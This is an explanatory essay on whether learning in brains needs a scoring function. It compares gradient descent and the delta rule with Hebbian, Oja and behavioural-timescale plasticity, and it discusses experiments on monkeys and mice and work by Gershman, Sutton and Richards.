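# Does human learning require a scoring function? Unsupervised learning, self-evaluation and the comparison with gradient-based training

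## What a scoring function is, and three ways to ask whether learning needs one

A scoring function is a rule that rates how well a system is doing with a single number. Most machine learning relies on such rules. To train a program to read handwritten digits, an engineer picks a formula whose value is low when the program puts most of its confidence on the right digit and high when it does not. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the program's internal settings to lower this value. "Objective function" and "cost function" are other names for a scoring function, and a "loss" is one where lower is better.

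People and animals also learn, but nobody gives them a scoring formula. Psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about whether anything in the brain does the same job. They disagree partly about how brains work, partly about what "learning" means, and partly about how much a mathematical description of a learner implies about what goes on inside it.

### Scores, errors and gradients

In mathematical terms a score takes in all of a system's adjustable settings, its parameters, and returns a single number. García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, write this as a function f from n parameters to one real number. In an artificial neural network, which consists of simple units that pass signals to one another, most of the parameters are weights: the strengths of the connections between units. Training means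 looking for weights that make f low, usually by many small steps of the form

new parameters = old parameters − η × d

where d is a direction and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Gradient descent takes d to be the gradient, a list with one slope for each parameter. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. Stepping against the slopes lowers the loss as fast as any small step can. In practice engineers estimate the slopes from a small random batch of examples, because going through all the data for every step would cost too much.

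A single connection can illustrate gradient descent. Suppose an input of 2 arrives over a connection with weight 0.5, so the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the right answer, called the target, is 3, the error is target minus output, or 2. A common choice of loss is half the squared error, here ½ × 2² = 2. The slope of this loss with respect to the weight is minus the error times the input, or −4, so the loss falls as the weight rises. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent adds 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 to the weight. The new weight is 0.9, the new output is 1.8, and the loss drops from 2 to 0.72.

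This is the delta rule, one of the oldest error-correcting rules for neural networks. *Learning in PDP Models*, a handbook chapter on the "parallel distributed processing" networks that psychologists took up in the 1980s, gives it in the same form: learning rate × (target − output) × input.

The delta rule changes a connection using the error, which has a sign, so a program could apply the rule without calculating the loss. An error signal carries the difference between what happened and what was wanted or predicted. In *The brain as a blueprint*, a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, Etter (2025) treats an error signal of zero as meaning that no connection needs to change. Etter adds that engineers usually state the objective explicitly when they train a network on labelled examples, whereas an animal's objective may be no more specific than survival, with physiological signals serving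 as errors.

Using a score does not require a gradient either. Someone who could read off the loss but knew no calculus could try a weight of 0.6 and find a loss of 1.62, then try 0.4 and find 2.42, and conclude that the weight should go up. García Fernández and colleagues review a large family of such methods, called zeroth-order methods, which use only the value of the score at the points they try. These methods need more trials, and many more when there are many parameters. So evidence that a learner does not follow a gradient would not, on its own, show that it learns without a score.

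A network with millions of connections, unlike one with a single connection, has a problem of credit assignment, which is working out which connections should change, and how, to improve the result. Etter compares this to deciding which moves did most to win or lose a game of chess. The delta rule works when every connection leads directly to an output unit, because each output has its own target. *Learning in PDP Models* points out that no teacher supplies targets for "hidden" units, which sit between input and output, so the delta rule fails for them.

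Backpropagation is the standard way around this. It starts from the errors at the output and works backward through the network one layer at a time. It calculates each hidden unit's contribution to the error from the contributions of the units it feeds and the strength of its connections to them. One backward pass yields the slope for every weight. Backpropagation computes the gradient and gradient descent uses it, though people often call the whole procedure "backpropagation". Few neuroscientists think that the brain runs the algorithm in its textbook form. Etter gives several reasons, including that the backward signals would need connections with exactly the same strengths as the forward ones.

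### Four kinds of learning

Researchers commonly sort learning by what the learner has to go on.

In supervised learning, the examples come with the right answers. *How learning unfolds in the brain* (Hennig, Oby and colleagues, 2021) introduces the subject with a network that learns to read digits. The network receives an image, outputs an answer and is then given the correct digit. A learning rule changes the network so that it will do better on that image next time. A pupil who mispronounces a French word and then hears the teacher say it properly is in much the same position.

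Reinforcement learning gives the learner less information. The learner gets a reward that reflects how good the result was, but not what would have been better. A program that plays thousands of games and receives one point for each win learns this way, as does a gambler trying to find out which of two slot machines pays more. The error signal here is the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. A gambler who expected 5 pounds and got 8 has an error of +3. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) gives the version for learners that look ahead. It adds the value of the learner's new situation to the reward, discounting that value because it lies in the future, and then subtracts the value the learner had predicted.

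In unsupervised learning, the learner is given neither answers nor rewards. A program can sort a shop's customers into groups by what they buy, without being given a list of groups. A traveller who hears an unfamiliar language for weeks may start to recognise recurring words well before knowing what any of them mean.

Self-supervised learning is unsupervised learning in which one part of the data serves as the target for a prediction from another part. Most of a language model's early training consists of predicting the next word of a text. A person learns in this way when they pick up a nearly empty milk carton, believing it to be full. The arm flies up, and the next lift is gentler because the feel of the carton has corrected the person's prediction.

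These labels describe the learner's circumstances but don't specify how the learning works, especially in the human examples. The mechanism can be unclear even in laboratory experiments. Hennig and colleagues describe experiments in which monkeys steer a cursor through the activity of about 90 neurons in the motor cortex. The experimenters choose how neural activity maps to cursor movement, then change the mapping so that the monkeys have to relearn how to steer. The monkeys see where the cursor goes and get a reward for hitting the target. Hennig and colleagues leave open whether the relearning resembles supervised learning, reinforcement learning or both.

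A learner without a teacher can still have an error signal, as next-word prediction shows. Given the words "she poured the tea into the", a language model spreads its probability over many possible continuations. Suppose it gives "cup" 25 per cent, and the next word is "cup". The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, about 1.39. If the model had given "cup" 50 per cent, the loss would have been 0.69. The text itself supplies the target, so there is a loss and a gradient at every word even though nobody labelled the sentence. People still choose the task. According to an explainer from the World Economic Forum (2020), the designers pick an architecture, a learning goal such as predicting what the network will see next, and a rule for change, and they leave the network to learn how each neuron should function.

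Grouping customers can also have a loss. One popular method chooses the groups to minimise the total squared distance between each customer and the centre of their group.

### The same connection without a target

Some learning rules don't use an error signal. The best known go back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that when one neuron takes part in firing another, the connection between them grows stronger. In the simplest mathematical version, the change in the connection's strength is the product of the learning rate, the input and the output. *A Theory of Local Learning* (2015) reserves the name "simple Hebb" for this version because researchers use "Hebbian" so broadly. The rule is local, meaning it changes a connection using only signals available at that connection.

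For the same connection, with input 2, weight 0.5 and output 1, the Hebbian rule adds 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2 to the weight, without using the target of 3. The weight becomes 0.7 and the output 1.4. Someone who knows the target can still calculate the loss, which has fallen from 2 to 1.28. Repeating both rules on the same input gives the following results.

| Steps taken | Output, error-correcting rule | Loss | Output, Hebbian rule | Loss |
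|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.72 | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 0.26 | 1.96 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 0.09 | 2.74 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2.74 | 0.03 | 3.84 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 2.84 | 0.01 | 5.38 | 2.83 |

After three steps the Hebbian connection is closer to the target, but only by luck. Its output grows by 40 per cent at every step whatever the target is, so it passes 3 and keeps growing (working Hebbian models add a way to limit this growth). The error-correcting rule takes smaller steps as the error shrinks.

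Learning can also involve a teacher without an error signal. In the Hebbian training demonstration in *Learning in PDP Models*, the experimenter sets the output unit to the correct activation and then applies the rule. Setting the output to 3 in the present example would give a change of 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6. The teacher influences the result, but no step subtracts the actual output from the correct one.

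### Meaning, mechanism and description

"Learning needs a scoring function" can be a claim about what the word "learning" means. Gershman holds that improvement on an objective, at least on average or in the long run, separates learning from other kinds of change. Wear and tear also changes an animal or a robot, but nobody calls that learning. A score that is part of the definition of learning is a defining score. De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors, in *What is learning?* (2013), define learning without one, as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment, and state that the changes need not be improvements. Usage does not settle whether the definition should include a score. Barron, Hebets and colleagues, in *Embracing multiple definitions of learning* (2015), collected definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and machine learning.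 Some include a measure of performance, but many do not.

What we should say about the Hebbian connection depends on how we define learning. If learning means improvement on a score, we have to choose the score first. Measured against the target of 3, the connection learned for three steps and then got worse. Under a definition like that of De Houwer and colleagues, which *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups* extends to systems other than organisms, the connection learned if a regularity, such as the repeated input, caused the change in how it responds, regardless of its distance from 3.

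The claim can also be about mechanism, meaning that the learner itself computes a score or an error derived from one. A score counts as computed if some physical signal in the learner carries it and it changes what the learner learns. A number that only an experimenter calculates does not count. With the single connection, this can be tested by changing the target and seeing whether the learning changes too. When the target moves from 3 to 0, the first step of the error-correcting rule changes from +0.4 to −0.2. The first Hebbian step is 0.2 in both cases, even though with a target of 0 it raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.98. The error-correcting connection therefore computes an error and the Hebbian one does not. The test is far harder to carry out on a brain, because nobody knows beforehand which signal to alter.

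The claim can also be descriptive, meaning that an observer can always find some score that the learner's changes improve, whether or not anything in the learner computes it. This is an attributed score. For the Hebbian connection, half the squared output is such a score, where higher is better. Its slope with respect to the weight is output × input, so a step of gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.1 adds 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2 to the weight, which is exactly the Hebbian step. *Receptive Field and Feature Map Formation in the Primary Visual Cortex* contains a similar derivation for a whole layer of model neurons, in which the Hebbian rule is gradient ascent on the strength of the layer's signal. The score correctly describes where the rule leads, but the rule doesn't depend on anything squaring the output or checking whether the square has increased.

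Scientists who study animals are often in the observer's position. In the cursor experiments, performance at any moment is the cursor's speed toward the target. Because the experimenters chose the mapping, they can write that speed as an exact function of the monkey's neural activity and say which changes in activity would raise it. This makes the speed an unusually good attributed score, but it does not show that any signal in the monkey's brain carries that score. Hennig and colleagues report that neural activity during learning does not always change in the way that improving the score would predict.

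## The view that learning is, by definition, improvement on a score

Definitions of learning that leave out performance have trouble excluding injury. A typist with a strain injury from years of work types more slowly than before. Experience caused this lasting change, but nobody would say that the typist has learned to type slowly. If learning has to be improvement on an objective, the change counts as damage because the typing got worse. For this reason, Gershman contrasts learning with wear and tear and calls objective functions central to all learning systems, natural and artificial. The claim does not require one supreme objective behind everything an animal does. Gershman doubts that reproductive fitness, or anything else, could be such an objective, and thinks that people make up new objectives as they go along.

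Defining learning as improvement alone is also too broad. Leather boots get more comfortable with wear, but they do not learn. An obvious repair is to require that the score belong to the learner in some way, since comfort is the wearer's standard and not the boots'.

### Sutton's argument from goals

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes a similar demand by a different argument. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he calls having a goal the essence of intelligence. He argues roughly that a system that learns during ordinary life needs some way to tell, during that life, whether what it did was right, so something has to make one action right and another wrong. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. On his view, no action is better than another without a goal, so no outcome could correct the system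 and it would have nothing to learn. Sutton is criticizing large language models, which he says copy what people say and have no goal of their own, although he grants that a model set to find a mathematical proof can have one.

Sutton also holds that a system that predicts what will happen, and then sees what happens, can check its prediction against the result. Yet when Patel suggests that predicting the next word is a language model's goal, Sutton rejects this because the prediction doesn't influence what comes next. By that standard, a weather forecaster's predictions serve no goal either, since they don't change the weather, but forecasters can learn to forecast better. Sutton therefore makes a good case that a learner needs some standard of right and wrong, but a much weaker case that the standard must be a goal in his sense. Sutton's requirement is also stricter than Gershman's definition,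 because an objective known only to an observer could satisfy the definition, whereas Sutton's reward has to reach the learner.

### Explaining a network by its objective

Neuroscientists have used the view mainly as a way to explain brain circuits. In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) propose explaining these circuits in terms of the three things engineers choose when they build an artificial network: the objective, the learning rule and the architecture, meaning which units connect to which.

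Suppose a unit in a digit-reading network responds to a short curve at the top of the image. A list of its weights would be long and would not explain why they have those values. A shorter account is that the objective rewards telling 9s from 4s, the architecture gives this unit input only from the top of the image, and the learning rule strengthened whatever helped. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on altered states of consciousness, lists training data as a fourth factor to specify. That seems right, since such a unit might not help a network trained without any 9s.

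Richards and Kording (2023), in *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients*, argue that physiologists have been thinking along these lines all along. People who study how connections between neurons change want to know how such changes can make an animal better at something. For small changes, calculus gives a general answer. The score changes by approximately

slope₁ × change₁ + slope₂ × change₂ + …

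with one term per connection. Suppose that strengthening one connection by a unit would raise the score by 3, and strengthening another by a unit would raise it by 1. A rule that strengthens the first by 0.1 and weakens the second by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, although it moved the second connection the wrong way. Any system that improves through small changes must therefore move with the gradient on balance, whether or not it calculates one. (A more recent theorem goes further and rewrites effective learning rules as gradient descent.)

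Familiar findings fit this picture. Hebbian rules do not change a connection when its input is silent, and the gradient there is zero because a silent input cannot have contributed to the result. Where dopamine controls learning, connections change when a reward is surprising and stay the same when everything goes as predicted. But the argument assumes the improvement. The Hebbian connection with a target of 3 moved with the gradient while its output was below the target and against it afterwards, and the target did not influence its movement in either period.

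According to the textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, no other method trains networks nearly as well as gradient descent. This is a good reason to look for something like gradients in the brain, but it has no bearing on what the word "learning" means.

### What recordings from monkeys show

A definition cannot fail an experiment. The claim that brain activity changes as an optimiser's would can, and Hennig and colleagues compared it with the evidence. The cursor experiments suit this purpose because the experimenters know exactly how neural activity affects performance. In simplified form, the cursor's speed toward the target is

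p = (M u) · x

where M is the mapping, u is the list of how active each neuron is, and x is an arrow of length one from the cursor toward the target.

Some of the evidence fits this view. With practice the monkeys steer straighter and earn rewards more often. Artificial networks that have learned a task also often show activity resembling that of neurons in animals doing the same task, as one would expect if both had optimised for it. But the resemblance does not show which objective was optimised. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which networks with different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual responses about equally well.

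Other findings fit this view badly. The activity of some neurons in the motor cortex tends to rise and fall together. Within a day, monkeys learned a new mapping better if it fit these shared patterns than if it required different ones. The patterns hardly changed, even where changing them would have improved performance. In an artificial network, by contrast, training can usually adjust whatever limits performance.

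Variability can also change the direction of learning. Suppose that a brain estimates the gradient by trying random variations in activity and moving toward those that worked well. Performance depends equally on two neurons, but the activity of one has a variance of 4 and the other a variance of 1. The best step would change both equally. Averaging the variations, weighted by how well each worked, instead gives a step in the ratio 4 to 1, because the first neuron varies more. This step still improves performance, but only by about 86 per cent as much as a step of the same length in the best direction. The brain could correct for this by dividing each neuron's change by its variance, if it could keep track of the variances.

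Monkeys also seem to learn by more than one process. Within a day, they mostly reuse patterns of activity they could already produce, choosing ones that suit the new mapping. Over weeks of practice, new patterns appear. In one study, the changes over hours seemed to reduce errors in the cursor's direction, while the changes over weeks seemed to raise the rate of reward, a difference that a single score for the task would not show.

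The optimisation view has most difficulty explaining changes in neural activity that have little to do with the task. Activity in the monkeys' motor cortex shifted in a stereotyped way after events such as a pause or a change of mapping. These shifts altered the cursor's speed and direction, and Hennig and colleagues think such changes may even account for most of the change in neural activity during learning. In a network that learns by gradient descent, by contrast, the task's gradient determines every change. Arousal or tiredness may cause the shifts in the monkeys, and some shifts may serve other purposes. In an arm-reaching experiment, for instance, a shift in activity outlasted the disturbance the subjects had adapted to, which could mean it helps to store the memory. Chueh, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Metaplasticity and continual learning*, attribute the gradual drift of neural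 activity to a combination of cellular mechanisms that work over periods from seconds to days.

Hennig and colleagues keep the optimisation view as "a promising starting point" while conceding that changes in neural activity are often hard to interpret as optimisation, even in simple tasks. Their version is hard to refute. They define a learning process as an optimisation process with its own objective, and they point out that activity moving the wrong way may reflect outside influences rather than a mistaken objective. This is sensible biology, but it means that researchers can always attribute a misfit to another objective or a disturbance. The experiments can therefore be evidence against a particular score, such as the cursor's speed toward the target, but hardly against the idea that there is some score.

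### Bad habits, conflicting aims and outside standards

Psychologists commonly define learning as lasting change that comes from experience, whether or not the change is an improvement. A child may come to fear all dogs after one bite, and an adult may get into the habit of smoking whenever the phone rings. Psychologists study both as learning. It would be odd to have to decide whether the fear is reasonable before saying that the child learned it.

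A defender can reply that a bad habit may be improvement toward a bad goal. Gershman discusses addiction in these terms. People seeking prescription drugs tamper with medical records or go from doctor to doctor until one prescribes them. Daily heroin users, who used about $36 worth a day in a 1985 study, organised their economic lives around paying for it. These people have become good at getting drugs. The reply works here because we can check the goal separately, by observing that a patient refused by one doctor goes to the next.

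Phobias are harder for the definition to explain, since the child gets no better at anything the child seems to want. The defender can cite Gershman's qualification that learning need only improve performance on average or in the long run. A gambler who happens to win on the worse of two slot machines may switch to it for a while and still be learning sensibly. Fearing an animal after one bite may likewise be a good policy across all the animals a child might meet, even if it is the wrong response to the neighbour's spaniel. But then whether the child learned anything depends on which situations go into the average, which the definition does not specify. If we may choose the situations and the goal afterwards, almost any change counts as an improvement, including the typist's, because slow typing is easier on the wrists. The definition therefore excludes wear and tear only if something limits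 which scores count.

Brains also perform many tasks, and these can conflict. Suppose that a tennis player's serve goes from 150 to 170 kilometres an hour while the share of serves landing in falls from 60 to 50 per cent. We could combine speed and accuracy into one score, but whether the player had improved would depend on the weights. The score rises by 10 if a percentage point is worth one kilometre an hour, and falls by 10 if it is worth three.

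*Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* proposes that the brain optimises many cost functions, which differ between areas and change as the brain develops. A cost function here defines the role that the neurons of an area get better at by changing their own properties. Learning can still be defined as improvement on a score, but only if the definition specifies which score. A player whose serve becomes faster but less accurate has learned to serve faster and unlearned some accuracy.

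*Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* accepts that reducing everything a circuit does to one number can be extremely difficult, and warns against objectives that are too simple. Early models showed that changes in connections could pick out the principal components of sensory input, roughly the few patterns that account for most of its variation, but sensory systems have to do much more than that. The paper still recommends defining a mathematical objective, because researchers can then work out exactly how a change in connections relates to the circuit's purpose.

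A score can measure learning without having helped to cause it. Suppose someone spends an afternoon in a museum and then takes a quiz that nobody had planned. They get 12 questions right, of which they could have answered 3 that morning. The quiz is a fair measure of what they learned, but it cannot have helped them learn it, because it did not exist yet. Similarly, a score that scientists use to judge a brain need not be among the causes of what the brain does.

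Defenders of this definition can still argue that a score is useful if it predicts something. In *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021) assume that neurons respond in ways that drive the network toward rewarding states, and infer the reward function from those responses. The inferred function predicts how the network should adapt if its surroundings or structure change. If the network adapted differently, we would have reason to doubt the function, so the method does more than relabel the network's activity. But it assumes that the network optimises something, and even repeated correct predictions would not show that any signal in the network carries the reward.

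### Whether an objective can be fixed in advance

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, object to the optimisation view because an animal has to work out which features of its surroundings matter before it can optimise anything. An optimisation problem needs a goal, a set of possible actions and a space of possible solutions to search. Unlike an animal, a program gets these from its programmer. Which features matter also depends on the animal. To a microscopic paramecium, water is like syrup that it has to drill through, while a porpoise hardly experiences the water's thickness and has to deal with its flow.

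Jaeger and colleagues argue that working out what is relevant cannot itself be entirely optimisation. Nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter in a situation, because there are endless ways to divide up a scene and relevant things share no property by which to recognise them. Treating the choice of what to consider as another optimisation problem requires another search space, which also has to be chosen, and so on without end. Rules of thumb do not help, because an animal has to recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can apply the right one. They conclude that living things make sense of the world by a process that no algorithm can fully capture.

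The regress starts only if the learner has to solve every level by optimising, and evolution may already have settled some levels. Hennig and colleagues note that brains come with built-in assumptions suited to the problems animals usually face. Jaeger and colleagues write that the right thing for an organism to do is, at a minimum, what keeps it alive, which could serve as a top-level standard. Survival is a score of sorts, and using it requires no list of relevant features. But they also stress that organisms constantly run into new situations, and "stay alive" is little help to a hungry animal deciding where to look for food on an unfamiliar hillside. A review of *Naturalizing relevance realization* explores whether unconventional kinds of computing could handle relevance, which would mean cognition could still be computational.

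Researchers can be interested in relevance and still believe in objectives. Richards and Lillicrap, who led the 2019 proposal to explain brains by their objectives, had written about relevance with John Vervaeke in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (2012). Vervaeke also co-wrote the 2024 critique.

The objection weakens theories of how brains learn more than it weakens the definition of learning. If the animal finds food more quickly each week, an observer can say that it has improved, however it came to notice the right things. But the objection does count against the claim that the animal was working from a complete specification of the problem when it arrived.

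The definitional view answers the question about meaning but not those about mechanism or description, so it leaves open whether the brain computes a score. A brain with only Hebbian connections would count as a learner whenever its changes tended to make it better at something, even if none of its signals carried a score or an error.

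## The view that local association is enough

Some researchers hold that brains learn mainly by changing each connection according to the activity around it, and that useful abilities develop without any signal that evaluates how well the brain is doing. Backpropagation gives every connection an explicit error signal. Feng and Du (2026) argue in *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* that the brain has no central source of such signals and so has to rely on local rules like Hebb's. However, they doubt that these rules are enough alone, and they add broadcast signals such as dopamine to help with credit assignment.

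Physiologists can find out whether connections in the brain change by such rules. But most of the evidence about whether the rules could produce what people and animals learn comes from computer models.

### Hebb's rule and Oja's correction

The Hebbian connection's output grew past the target of 3 because, under Hebb's rule, a stronger connection produces a larger output, which makes the next change larger too. Real neurons also cannot have firing rates below zero, so the product of input and output would never be negative and no connection would ever weaken. Eventually every connection in regular use would be as strong as the cell allows.

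Oja's rule, named after the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja, adds a term that weakens the connection:

change = η × (output × input − output² × weight)

The rule is still local, since a connection needs only its own input, its own weight and the output of the cell it feeds.

Suppose a cell has two inputs, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The first input is always 2 or −2, the second is always 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. Both inputs average zero, so their variances are their average squares, 4 and 1. When the inputs are 2 and 1, the output is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If we leave out the learning rate, the first weight changes by 2 × 2 − 2² × 0.6 = 1.6 and the second by 2 × 1 − 2² × 0.8 = −1.2. When the inputs are 2 and −1, the output is 0.4 and the changes are 0.704 and −0.528. The other two combinations reverse the signs of both input and output, so they give the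 same changes again. The average change is 1.152 for the first weight and −0.864 for the second.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to about 0.715 and 0.714. The variance of the cell's output rises from 2.08 to about 2.56, though a little of the increase comes from the weights being slightly larger overall. Two more average steps bring the variance to about 3.45. It tends to 4 as the weights approach 1 and 0, where the output equals the first input. Plain Hebbian learning would have raised the variance faster, to about 3.60 after one step, but the variance would have kept growing without limit.

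*Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that, on average, Oja's rule turns a cell's weights toward the first principal component of its inputs, the combination that varies most, and brings the sum of the squared weights to 1. An observer can therefore say that the cell maximises the variance of its output for weights of that size. The variance is an attributed score, because nothing in the cell measures it.

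There is a complication, however. The same rule can also be written as

change = η × output × (input − output × weight)

and the part in brackets looks like an error. Output times weight is what the input would be if someone reconstructed it from the output alone. With inputs of 2 and 1, the reconstruction of the first input is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is 0.8 too low, and 0.8 times the output of 2 is again 1.6. The algebra does not determine whether a cell that follows Oja's rule computes an error. A cell could strengthen connections through joint activity and let them decay through a separate process, in which case no signal would carry the difference. Another cell could build the reconstruction and subtract it. Both would learn the same thing, and only a look inside would distinguish them.

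### Competition between cells

If many cells receive the same inputs and all follow Oja's rule, they all end up with the same principal component. Competitive learning avoids this by having cells inhibit one another, so that those responding most to an input change most. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (Hua, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a soft version, which converts a layer's outputs into shares that add up to 1. For example, outputs of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each cell's share then replaces its output as the multiplier in front of the brackets in Oja's rule.

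Suppose one cell happens to respond slightly more than its neighbours to vertical edges. It gets most of the change whenever a vertical edge appears, so it responds even more strongly to the next one, and its neighbours can come to respond to edges at other angles. The layer sorts its inputs into kinds, much as the shop's program sorted customers, without anyone naming the kinds beforehand.

Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, point out that such competition is not entirely local, since it usually relies on inhibition across a whole layer. This weakens the claim to strict locality but does not introduce a score, because the inhibition depends on how active the neighbouring cells are, not on how well the layer sorts its inputs.

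### Spike timing and place fields

Real neurons communicate by firing brief pulses called spikes. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection strengthens when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens when it fires shortly after. This is close to what Hebb had in mind, because an input can only help to cause a spike if it comes first.

The time window is tens of milliseconds, far too short to link a sound with food that arrives three seconds later. Madar, Milstein and colleagues review this and other limits in *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity*. Lasting strengthening takes many pairings, and in one experiment with natural levels of calcium, pairs of single spikes had no effect, although bursts of spikes did. They also consider Hebbian rules a poor fit for learning from feedback, because correlations do not solve the credit assignment problem.

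A very different rule operates in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory. Many neurons there are place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in one place, its place field. Bittner, Milstein and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, recorded from inside single neurons in the hippocampal area CA1 while mice ran laps on a treadmill. They chose neurons that had fired at no particular location for at least five minutes. Seven of these neurons naturally produced plateau potentials, which are long electrical surges in a neuron's branches, and the experimenters induced them in another 20 by injecting current. On later laps the neuron had a place field near the spot where the surge had occurred. In the natural cases, the place field took an average of 1.4 laps with a plateau to form, and a single lap could be enough.

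The strengthened inputs included ones that had been active several seconds before the plateau, when the neuron was not firing. If the window is that long, a mouse that runs faster should end up with a wider place field, because it covers more ground in the same time. Bittner and colleagues found that place fields widened by about 2.5 centimetres for every extra centimetre per second of running speed. In brain slices, five pairings of an input with a simultaneous plateau roughly tripled the strength of the connection. The effect was still measurable when the input came nearly four seconds before the plateau or more than two seconds after it. Madar and colleagues put the largest possible change at 8 to 16 times that of spike-timing-dependent plasticity.

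This behavioural-timescale plasticity therefore needs neither the repetition nor the causation in Hebb's original proposal, and it does not obviously need an error signal. In the usual model, an active input leaves a local trace that fades over seconds, the plateau leaves a wider trace in the neuron, and the connection changes according to how much the two overlap. According to *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, weak inputs tend to get stronger and strong ones weaker, so a plateau in a new place can move an existing place field there.

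But something has to trigger the plateau. Bittner and colleagues speculated that unfamiliar events, rewards or punishments make plateaus more likely, which would make the plateau an instructive signal and the learning "neither autonomous nor correlative". Grienberger and Magee (2022), in *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, found good evidence for an instructive signal. As mice learned where on a 180-centimetre belt they would get a drink, the density of place cells near that spot more than doubled. When the researchers used light to suppress input from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region, whenever the mouse was within 18 centimetres of the reward, the extra place cells did not develop. In a second environment, where a flashing light came on 50 centimetres before the reward, place cells were densest around the light.

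An instructive signal need not be a score. In Grienberger and Magee's model, evenly spread entorhinal input would trigger about twice as many plateaus near the reward because the mice spent about twice as long there. The actual increase was about threefold, and the model came closer to it when the researchers added the more reliable entorhinal activity they had recorded around the reward. The model does not require a signal for how well the mouse was doing, just as the Hebbian teacher sets the output to the correct value without calculating an error. It is also unclear how much the extra place cells help. Suppressing the input did not change how the mice ran or licked, but the researchers had targeted only a small group of neurons, partly to avoid disturbing behaviour.

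### Arguments against one objective for the whole brain

Montanari and colleagues point out that backpropagation is not local, and that its separate backward phase is hard to reconcile with neural circuits that run continuously. Neuroscientists also know of no circuit that delivers one loss to every connection in the brain. Dopamine and similar chemicals reach many cells at once, but that is very different from delivering a single number that covers everything a brain does. This is a strong argument against one global loss, but it has little force against the proposal that different brain areas optimise different cost functions, because a local score needs no brain-wide broadcast.

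Brains also appear to use many learning rules. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, followed individual connections in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. They compared connections on apical branches, which extend toward the surface of the brain, with connections on the same neurons' basal branches, which spread out around the cell body. Basal connections tended to strengthen when they were active as the neuron fired, which fits Hebb's rule. Apical connections tended to strengthen when they were active together with nearby connections. When the researchers stopped the neurons from firing, the basal connections strengthened less, but the apical ones changed as before. So the apical connections do not follow Hebb's rule in its usual form, which requires the receiving neuron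 to be active.

UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* compares connections to ants that do their own jobs without knowing the colony's goals. Komiyama concludes that different parts of a single neuron carry out distinct computations in parallel. Plasticity also appears to vary between brain regions. Madar and colleagues report that in familiar surroundings the time window for behavioural-timescale plasticity is symmetric in the hippocampal area CA3 but lopsided in CA1, and that slices of prefrontal cortex show a different pattern again.

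This variety is good evidence against a single update formula for the whole brain, but weaker evidence against a shared score. An engineer could train one half of a network by backpropagation and the other half by trial and error, and both halves would still lower the same loss. Richards and Kording's argument about small changes also holds regardless of how many rules produced them. Still, the variety makes it less safe to assume a shared score, especially since some mixtures of plasticity rules may follow no gradient.

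### Sensory activity as the thing to reduce

*A Foundational Theory for Decentralized Sensory Learning* (Mårtensson, Enander and colleagues at the company IntuiCell, 2025) offers a different account of what local rules are for. It begins with single-celled organisms. A shortage of nutrients inside the cell or a harmful chemical outside it sets off signals, and the cell responds in ways that tend to stop those signals. In one experiment, an amoeba had to cross a barrier of an unpleasant chemical to reach food. It eventually crossed, and did so much faster the next time, but only when the barrier contained the same chemical.

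On this theory, neurons evolved to carry such problem signals to cells that could act on them. Each neuron adapts its connections so that the activity reaching it falls over time, much as a thermostat reduces the difference between a room's temperature and its setting. Mårtensson and colleagues say that such learning needs no global error measure, but they also write that a good enough minimum of sensory activity can be "the complete reward signal of the network".

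That sounds like a score. If a neuron's incoming activity drops from 10 to 6 after its connections change, and the neuron keeps the change because of the drop, it has computed a score. The proposal moves the score from the whole brain to each cell, but it does remove the total. Mårtensson and colleagues accept that solving an urgent problem can let another one grow. If incoming activity falls from 10 to 4 in one cell and rises from 3 to 8 in another, no cell adds up the figures, although an observer could do so and find a small improvement, from 13 to 12.

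A cell could also reduce its incoming activity just by weakening its connections, without solving the problem that caused the activity. Under the theory, cells must instead pass a problem on until something resolves it, and Mårtensson and colleagues argue that natural selection would remove organisms that ignored their problems. This is plausible, but it means that low activity is not the whole standard, because which ways of achieving it count depends on survival. The theory is also still a set of conjectures, which Mårtensson and colleagues support mainly by reinterpreting known biology.

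### How well Hebbian networks recognise images

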